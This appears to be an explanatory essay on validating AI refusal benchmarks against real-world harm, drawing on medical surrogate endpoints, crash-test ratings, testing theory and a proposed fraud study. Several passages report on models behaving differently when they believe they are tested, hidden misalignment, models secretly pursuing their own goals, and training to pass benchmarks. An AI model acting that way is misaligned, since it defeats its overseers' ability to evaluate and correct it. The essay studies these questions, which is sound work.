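The criterion is hard to test because it requires evidence that the treatment has no remaining effect, and a small trial can easily miss one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

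A surrogate that passes validation may still not be a cause of the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the surrogate and the outcome may share causes. For example, a careful developer may produce models with high refusal scores and also ban criminals quickly. Scores would then predict harm across developers, but a careless developer that raised only its score might not prevent any harm.

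### What can many trials show that one can't?

Researchers now often compare the results of many trials. Each trial gives two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (α) and its effect on the outcome (β). Plotted on a graph, each trial is one point, and researchers fit a line through the points:

β = c + d × α + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that α explains. If it is close to 1, we can predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate, but if it is close to 0, we can learn almost nothing from the surrogate about which treatments work.

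A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes well and still fail this test. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that this happens fairly often, and quotes the statisticians Fleming and DeMets as saying that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". One reason is that a treatment can affect the outcome directly, as the drugs in CAST apparently did. Another is that doctors may change a patient's treatment after seeing the surrogate measurement.

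AI developers also act on their test results. A company that sees a poor refusal score may add filters before it releases the model, and the model may then do little harm. An analyst who compared scores with later harm would conclude that the benchmark was useless, even though the poor score led the company to add the filters that prevented the harm.

Weir and Taylor also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that lets us predict an improvement in the outcome. Suppose 20 trials of safety training found that larger gains in refusal rate generally went with larger falls in fraud, but the results varied so much that only a gain of at least 15 percentage points reliably predicted any fall. A gain of 5 points would then give us little reason to expect less fraud.

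None of the AI trials described so far could add a point to such a graph, because none randomly assigned people to models with different safety scores and then measured harm.

### When do regulators accept a surrogate?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts imperfect evidence. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) explains the FDA's three categories of surrogate endpoints. The examples come from the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*.

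| Category | Evidence that it predicts benefit | What it can support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | A clear mechanism and clinical data | Traditional approval | Blood pressure, for hypertension |
| Reasonably likely | A strong scientific case, but clinical data don't yet settle it | Accelerated approval for serious conditions | Amyloid plaques in the brain, for Alzheimer's disease |
| Candidate | Still under evaluation | No approval | |

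After an accelerated approval, the FDA has required companies to run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. If these trials fail to show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate measure for that use.

Whether regulators accept a measure also depends on the disease, the patients and how the drug works. For example, the FDA accepts bone density as the main measure for osteoporosis drugs in men, but only after the drug has been shown to prevent spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Similarly, a refusal score might be good enough evidence for a new version of a chatbot if an earlier study had linked that score to harm in a similar product. It would be weaker evidence for an agent that controls a computer. Most refusal benchmarks would currently count as candidates, because it is plausible that they predict harm but there is hardly any data on whether they do.

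### Do crash-test ratings predict deaths?

Drug regulators can require randomised trials, but car safety researchers can't randomly assign people to crashes. They instead compare cars' safety ratings with the outcomes of past crashes, which is closer to what AI researchers could do.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crashes new cars and awards them stars. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used Swedish police reports of collisions between two cars from 1994 to 2000. Comparing two drivers in the same collision helps to control for how violent it was. For each star rating, they calculated

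Relative risk = (both drivers injured + only the rated car's driver injured) / (both drivers injured + only the other driver injured)

For severe or fatal injuries in three-star cars, this ratio is (68 + 59) / (68 + 140) = 0.61, so drivers of these cars suffered such injuries 39% less often than the drivers they collided with. But heavier cars protect their occupants better, and the three-star cars were the heaviest, so Lie and Tingvall adjusted the risks by 7% for every 100 kg.

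| Stars | Average weight | Severe or fatal injury, unadjusted | Severe or fatal injury, adjusted | Any injury, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,260 kg | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1,450 kg | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1,362 kg | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.04 |

Before the adjustment, three-star cars seemed slightly safer than four-star cars. Afterwards, the order matched the ratings, and each extra star was associated with about a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury. The stars did not predict the overall risk of injury, and most injuries were minor. Only 59 severe or fatal cases involved four-star cars.

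A much larger Swedish study, covering 102,466 collisions up to 2018, did find a difference for injuries of any kind. In *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator*, Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer calculate from its results that the relative risk of death was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. They also criticise the study because the five-star cars had collided with different kinds of cars than the two-star cars had, and because its analysis did not make full use of the pairing of cars in each collision.

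In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tests side impacts by driving a 1,500 kg barrier into a car at 50 km/h. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund divided the number of drivers killed in left-side impacts from 2000 to 2009 by the estimated number involved in them. All the cars had side airbags as standard, so the study tested how well the rating predicts death risk among cars that already have them.

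| Rating for driver protection | Driver deaths | Deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes | Reduction compared with "poor", adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 92 | 70% |
| Acceptable | 44 | 136 | 64% |
| Marginal | 99 | 190 | 49% |
| Poor | 64 | 347 | |

Adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight made little difference to the result, but these factors can't fully reflect how recklessly people drive.

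Occupants of cars rated good in the side test died 68% less often per registered car in impacts on their own side, but also 65% less often in rear-end crashes, which the test doesn't imitate. Teoh and Lund think a stronger passenger compartment helps in many kinds of crash. That is plausible, but safer drivers may also have chosen the better-rated cars. AI researchers could similarly check whether models with high fraud-refusal scores also cause less harm of kinds that the training couldn't affect. If they do, differences between their users would be a likely explanation.

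### Which tests failed, and why?

Teoh and Lund also tested the parts of the rating separately. Only the strength of the car's structure still predicted deaths after they adjusted for the other parts. Cars with a good head-and-neck rating had a higher death risk than those rated acceptable, but the difference wasn't significant and only two vehicle models were below "good". Researchers can't tell whether a test predicts anything when almost every car passes it, and the same is true of saturated refusal benchmarks.

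Bäumer and colleagues describe a European project that also found no significant link between Euro NCAP's early pedestrian ratings and the severity of pedestrians' injuries in British, German or French data. The project could compare only one-star cars with two-star cars, which may have been too similar to show a difference. A later German study of 7,576 accidents used detailed point scores and found that each extra point was associated with a 2.5% relative reduction in the pedestrian's probability of dying.

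Car makers have also designed cars to do well on a particular test. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and many manufacturers strengthened their cars. A driver in a car rated good is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than one in a car rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). But IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when engineers tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did well enough to earn a good rating on that side too. In the Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure in up to 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

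IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker, since every car has a driver. The higher ratings reflected better protection for drivers, but a buyer who took them as ratings for the whole car would have been wrong about the passenger seat. Similarly, training a model to refuse direct requests in English may prevent some harm without preventing harm from the same requests in another language.

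Outcome data can also help researchers replace a test that no longer distinguishes between products. IIHS stopped using its old test of head restraints in 2022 because nearly every car earned a good rating, even though insurance claims showed that some of these cars protected people from neck injuries better than others. Its researchers tested seats from 36 vehicles at three speeds, looked for measurements that went with higher claim rates, and built a new test around them (IIHS, 2026). Only four of the first 18 small SUVs earned a good rating on the new test. Because the researchers examined many measurements on just 36 vehicles, some of the correlations could be due to chance, so IIHS will need claims from later cars to confirm that the new test works.

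### Where does the comparison with AI fail?

A crash test imitates the harmful event, including the forces on a human body, while a refusal benchmark covers only the model's answer and not what anyone does with it. Refusal scores may therefore be less closely related to real harm than crash test scores are.

Crash researchers also have much better records. The US register that Teoh and Lund used covers every fatal crash on public roads and includes enough of each vehicle's identification number to identify its model. AI incident collections are far less complete, and often nobody knows which AI model was involved. Researchers would also need to know how many people used each AI model for a given purpose, and only the developers have those figures.

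Time is another problem. Teoh and Lund needed ten years of crashes to find 64 driver deaths in poor-rated cars, whereas AI companies often replace a model within months. A company can also change a model's filters without changing the model's name. Researchers could combine data from many models, as they do from many drug trials, but the result would apply to new models only if the link between score and harm stayed roughly the same.

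For deliberate misuse, the link between test results and real-world harm may not last, because criminals adapt. Strengthening the driver's side of a car doesn't cause more crashes on the passenger's side, but a fraudster can look for a way around a chatbot's refusal. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain aren't trying to defeat its safeguards, so the methods of crash research should work better for bad medical advice than for fraud.

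## What evidence would justify treating a benchmark score as a safety claim?

Nobody has yet linked refusal scores to harm the way crash researchers linked side-impact ratings to deaths. Developers and buyers still have to act on these scores, so they need to decide how strong a claim a score can support. Educational testers have worked on this problem for decades, because an exam is useful only if its results predict what people do afterward.

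### What exactly do we validate?

The testing researcher Michael Kane argued that we should validate a particular use of a score, not the test itself. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain his approach as a chain of four inferences. For a fraud benchmark, they would be:

1. Scoring: the judge's grade reflects whether the model helped with the fake bank email.
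2. Generalisation: the total score reflects how the model would do on all the fraud prompts that the testers could have written.
3. Extrapolation: the model's performance on test prompts reflects what it does when real people ask.
4. Decision: that behaviour is a good enough reason to do something, such as releasing the model or buying it.

The first link between a score and harm consists of scoring and generalisation, and the second is extrapolation. The decision covers both what people can do with the model and how much harm results, because a buyer who wants less fraud has no reason to pay for refusals that don't reduce it.

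Cook and Hatala illustrate the last inference with a blood test for prostate cancer. The test is reliable, and its results are strongly associated with the disease. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it often gives a positive result in men without cancer, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. It is still useful for monitoring men after treatment. The same test can therefore be valid for one use and not for another.

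In Kane's method, before collecting any data, the testers state the intended use, list the assumptions behind it, and decide which are most doubtful. They then look for evidence on the most doubtful ones. This order matters because evidence for one inference can't make up for missing evidence on another. Doubling the number of prompts in a benchmark strengthens the generalisation inference, but it doesn't help if the main doubt is whether fraudsters give up after a refusal.

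The evidence needed depends on what is at stake. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* applies Kane's inferences to a checklist for preparing a surgical robot. The evidence supports the scoring and, in part, the inference from test performance to real practice. The study concludes that trainers can use the checklist to give feedback, but not yet to accredit surgeons. Most refusal benchmarks are in a similar position, since developers can use them to find faults in a model long before anyone could use them to certify it.

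The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a property of the test rather than of how it is used. Stewart and colleagues adopted this stricter view for their audit of HarmBench, so they asked whether refusal is a single attribute.

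Suppose a benchmark mixes several attributes, but models with higher scores reliably help with fewer scams. On Kane's view, a buyer can use the score to choose a model, even though on Borsboom's view it doesn't measure a tendency to refuse. Kane's view seems more useful for the buyer's immediate decision. But a buyer who doesn't know why the score predicts scams can't tell when it will stop predicting them, which could happen if developers start training on similar prompts.

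### Which claims need which evidence?

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) adapt these ideas to AI. They distinguish between a criterion, which we can observe directly, and a construct, which we can't. The evidence we need depends on how far the claim is from what the test measured.

Suppose a developer has measured a model's refusal rate on 400 fraud prompts. If the developer claims only that the model would refuse new prompts of the same kind about as often, it has to show that the prompts cover the relevant kinds of fraud (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings (external validity). If it claims that the model seldom helps real fraudsters, that is a different criterion, so it also needs evidence that the score predicts that behaviour (criterion validity, which includes predictive validity). If it claims that the model "has a strong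 tendency to refuse harmful requests", that tendency is a construct, so the developer needs the kind of audit that Stewart and colleagues carried out.

Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of acting on the scores. A benchmark could measure refusal accurately and still do damage if developers respond by making models refuse harmless medical questions.

Under this framework, a flawed test can still support a narrow claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends a similar procedure, in which researchers state the inference they want to draw, collect evidence for and against its assumptions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They may then be able to claim that "this model refused 99% of direct English requests for phishing emails" but not that "this model is safe." Readers can make a similar check by asking the two questions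 that *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends for any evaluation: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support?

### How does a safety case organise the argument?

A safety case turns such a chain into a document that a critic can check step by step. It begins with a claim about a system in a stated use, divides it into smaller claims, and continues until evidence can support each one. For example, a company might claim that releasing its chatbot will cause at most 50 additional frauds a year, because:

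- people will ask it for help with fraud at most 10,000 times a year
- the model and its filters together will let through at most 2% of those requests, or 200 answers
- at most a quarter of those answers will lead to a fraud that would not have happened otherwise

A refusal benchmark tests only the middle claim, and only partly, because that claim also depends on the filters. The company might support the other claims with usage records and an uplift study. Each step also needs a warrant, meaning a reason why the evidence supports the claim, and a critic can accept the evidence but reject the warrant. For example, if the evidence is a 1% failure rate on a benchmark, the warrant might be that earlier models failed about as often in real use as on the test.

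Confidence falls quickly when an argument depends on several steps. Someone who is 80% sure of each of four independent steps should be only 41% sure that all four hold (0.8⁴ = 0.41). If a step fails, the conclusion could still be true, but the argument would no longer support it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a stricter rule in its review of evidence about AI systems escaping human control. It rates the content, construct and external validity of each study, and treats a claim as speculative if any of the three is insufficient. However, it leaves out criterion validity, so a claim could earn its highest rating even if no one had compared the test results with a later outcome.

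### How far can one score take us?

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4 of 400 prompts, a failure rate of 1%. If the prompts are a random sample of some larger set, we can calculate a 95% interval for the failure rate on the whole set. One common method, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.01), n is the number of prompts (400), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 0.4% to 2.5%.

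Even this interval may be too narrow. Testers often write a few scenarios and then vary the wording. If the 400 prompts are 40 scenarios with ten versions each, a model that fails one version will probably fail others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same scenario. With ρ = 0.5, the 400 prompts provide as much information as 73 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.1% to 7%.

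The judge's mistakes also affect the score. If it wrongly fails 0.5% of safe answers, about two of the four failures are probably false alarms. No interval accounts for the difference between the prompts testers write and the requests people make.

The table starts with the narrowest claim and adds one inference at a time.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Strongest evidence now |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed 4 of these 400 prompts | Accurate grading and repeated runs | Comparisons of LLM judges with people and with other judges |
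| It fails about 1% of similar prompts | Prompts sampled from a defined set, and agreement with other tests of the same attribute | Audits that found a broad but not unified tendency to refuse |
| It fails about 1% of such requests in real traffic | Failure rates in use, with checks on the judge | OpenAI's deployment simulation, whose forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five |
| Its refusals make users less able to cause harm | A trial that randomly gives people models with different scores | Uplift trials, none of which compared models in this way |
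| Its refusals reduce harm | Records of harm with and without the refusals | None that links a refusal score to harm |

Further down the table, the evidence gets weaker and the claims get closer to what buyers and regulators care about. The 1% figure usually stops being meaningful at the claim about real traffic, because testers choose hard prompts on purpose. A developer may still be able to show that a model that fails half as often as another on the test also fails about half as often in use, even if the failure rates on the test and in use are very different.

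That step also assumes what Cheema calls evaluation invariance, which means the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested.

### Why is a bad score more informative than a good one?

MLCommons warns that a good result on its AILuminate benchmark does not establish that a system is safe, although a bad result does reveal a problem. If a model writes working instructions for a bomb, we know it can. But to conclude from 400 refusals that it won't, we have to assume that the prompts covered the right topics, that other wordings wouldn't have worked, and that the model behaves the same way in real use.

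Suppose half of all models are unsafe in use, and a benchmark passes 95% of the safe models but also 60% of the unsafe ones, because their developers trained them on similar prompts. Failing the benchmark raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 50% to 89%, but passing only lowers it to 39%, so a pass is only weak evidence of safety.

A good score is weak evidence of safety because unsafe models can pass too easily, but better tests can change that. If only 10% of the unsafe models passed the same benchmark, a pass would lower the chance that a model is unsafe to about 10%, which would be strong evidence. Nobody can currently state this pass rate for a refusal benchmark, because that would require knowing which models turned out to be unsafe.

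Bad scores can also mislead. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worse in some tests than in similar real situations, and a judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. A bad score justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that people will come to harm. A buyer who reads an MLCommons grade of "Very Good" may not read the organization's warning.

### What are benchmarks good for without validation?

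Benchmarks are cheap, fast and repeatable, which is enough for some uses. One is regression testing, in which software companies check after every change that old features still work. A developer can use a refusal benchmark in the same way. Suppose the old version of a model failed 4 of 400 prompts and the new version fails 14, including three that the old one also failed. The new version then fails 11 prompts that the old one passed, and passes one that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. Within hours, the developer has found a change worth investigating, without having to know whether the prompts resemble real traffic.

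A developer can use a benchmark as a regression test to find suspicious answers, then check them by hand. An uplift trial is too slow for this. Even a saturated benchmark is useful here, since a sudden drop from 99% to 90% would be a clear warning. Rejecting all unvalidated benchmarks would leave developers with no quick way to notice such a drop.

Comparisons between different companies' models need more evidence. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, argues that using the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, testers could try the same 50 jailbreaks on two models when one model's developer had already blocked them. The result would measure that model's resistance to known attacks, but something closer to general resistance for the other. Conversely, testers might need different attacks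 for each model to measure how well it resists a determined attacker.

An unvalidated benchmark can justify looking into a problem, delaying a release or asking a supplier for an explanation, because these decisions do little harm if the score is misleading. Removing a filter because the model "already refuses 99%" needs stronger evidence, since a mistake could harm people.

### What do developers and regulators do now?

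Some developers acknowledge these limits. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

The guidance defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including whether an answer makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. It then summarises the task as judging whether the model did the right thing with a given input, which is a different standard. A judge can decide whether refusing the request for a fake bank email was right by reading the conversation, but would have to find out what the fraudster did next to know whether the refusal made fraud less likely.

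For catastrophic risks, Anthropic already makes arguments that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk from models acting against their developers' intentions. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* bases its assessment of this risk on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company has considered the right threats.

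Anthropic's report says it is "very unlikely" that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, and supports this with four claims that use weaker words such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion makes sense if they are independent. If each line of evidence is three times as probable when the models are well behaved as when they aren't, four independent lines would cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of 81. But if all four depend on models behaving normally during tests, they could fail together, and the true factor might be closer to three. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, so critics can see which assumption to challenge, which a single benchmark score wouldn't show them.

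In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

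The reason for judging risk to be low matters as much as the judgment itself. If risk is low because models can't yet do serious damage, good behaviour in tests adds little to the argument, which will stop holding as models become more capable. A company that reported only "low risk" and a high alignment score would encourage readers to assume that the score explains the low risk.

The October review was also limited because it was relatively light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto it, though it removed nothing. METR had more access in November for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore agree with a company's overall claim without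 agreeing about when the company should act.

Benchmark scores also carry legal weight in the EU. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and that developers of those models have more obligations. If the benchmarks miss the risk, the classification may give a false sense of security.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, developers of models with systemic risk commit to evaluations with internal validity (the result is correct within the test), external validity (the result is informative about behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. The Code also calls for independent evaluators in many cases and for monitoring after release. But it doesn't set a minimum for how well a test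 must predict real behaviour, and a developer can meet its requirements without comparing a refusal score with harm. Monitoring could eventually supply the data for such a comparison.

### What would a validation study look like?

A study that tested all four links would have to change a model's refusals without changing much else, and then count harm. Fraud is a good subject because it is common and banks record it. The study could work like this:

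1. Before it begins, the researchers publish a forecast. For example, they might predict that a new safeguard that halves failures on a fraud benchmark will also halve the model's failures on real fraud requests and reduce confirmed frauds by 20%. They also state which results would count against the benchmark.
2. The developer introduces the safeguard in stages, and chance decides which group of accounts gets it first. The model's other abilities stay the same.
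3. An independent organisation receives the outcome data from banks and matches it to the groups. The developer can't see these data or change the analysis before the results are final.
4. Other developers repeat the study with different models and safeguards.

With a staged introduction, every group eventually gets the safeguard, so the study is easier to defend ethically than one that withholds it permanently.

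| Accounts | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–16 | Weeks 17–24 | Weeks 25–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New |

Researchers could then estimate

log(expected frauds per account) = group effect + period effect + β × safeguard

where "safeguard" is 1 if the group has the new version and 0 if it doesn't. The group effect allows for lasting differences between groups, and the period effect allows for changes that affect everyone, such as a rise in fraud before Christmas. A β of −0.22 would mean that the safeguard reduced fraud by about 20%, because e^−0.22 ≈ 0.80. In practice there should be dozens of groups, since three are too few to show how much fraud varies between groups by chance.

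The banks should count all frauds by the account holders, whether or not a chatbot was involved. Otherwise a fraudster who switched to another model after a refusal would look like a success for the safeguard. Some fraudsters would also open new accounts in a group that still had the old version, which would make the safeguard look less effective than it is.

Such a study would need more users than a small company has, though the largest chatbots have enough. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers would need about 355 frauds in the group without the safeguard and 284 in the group with it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in fraud. If 20 in every 100,000 account holders commit a recorded fraud each year, they would have to follow about 1.8 million accounts per group for a year. Detecting a 50% fall would take only about 250,000 accounts per group. The staged design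 would need different numbers, and more accounts if a few people commit many of the frauds.

One such study would validate one use of one benchmark for one kind of harm. Repeating it with many models and safeguards would show whether larger gains in the score go with larger falls in fraud. Medical researchers validate surrogate endpoints the same way. Even then, the relationship might not hold once developers trained their models to do well on the benchmark, so someone would have to keep checking it.

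This design can't work for biological attacks or other rare disasters, because there would be too few events to count and delaying a safeguard would be indefensible. For those risks, people making safety cases will have to rely on capability tests, uplift studies and direct tests of safeguards, and acknowledge that nobody has observed the link between those results and real-world harm.

### Who could run it, and what stands in the way?

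No single organisation has everything the study needs. Developers control the models and can see the conversations, while banks and the police know about the frauds. An independent evaluator, a university or a government institute would have to bring the two together.

The cooperation between companies has some precedents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to that of employees, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside teams with this kind of access should try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. The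 proposal is concerned with models that secretly pursue their own goals, but an outside team could also try to falsify a claim such as "a higher score on this benchmark means fewer frauds".

Secrecy is one obstacle. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. A fraud study would depend less on such information, since readers need the scores, the groups and the outcomes but not the training methods. The contract could therefore guarantee in advance that those figures will be published.

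Privacy is a harder problem. Matching chatbot accounts to bank records could expose people who have done nothing wrong, and account holders might reasonably object. The independent organisation could match encrypted identifiers and release only totals for each group. But it would still need a legal basis for receiving the data, and the rules differ between countries.

Outside evaluators also need to be independent in practice. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports continuing questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Even without a financial stake, an evaluator that relies on a developer for access has a reason to avoid disappointing it. Public funding and a right to publish would reduce this pressure.

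Developers may also have little to gain from taking part in studies of whether benchmark scores predict real-world harm. A study that found no link between refusals and fraud would make a good score less useful in marketing, while a company that doesn't take part can keep reporting its scores as before. Regulators and large buyers could change this by giving less weight to scores that haven't been linked to real-world harm.

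An easier first step would test only whether scores predict behaviour in use. Developers could give an independent evaluator the refusal rates of ten models on real fraud requests, along with samples for checking the judge. The evaluator could then compare those rates with the models' benchmark scores. With ten models, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could detect only a fairly strong link. But it would not require bank records or delaying any safeguard, and much of the data may already exist, such as in the misuse records that Zhang and colleagues describe.
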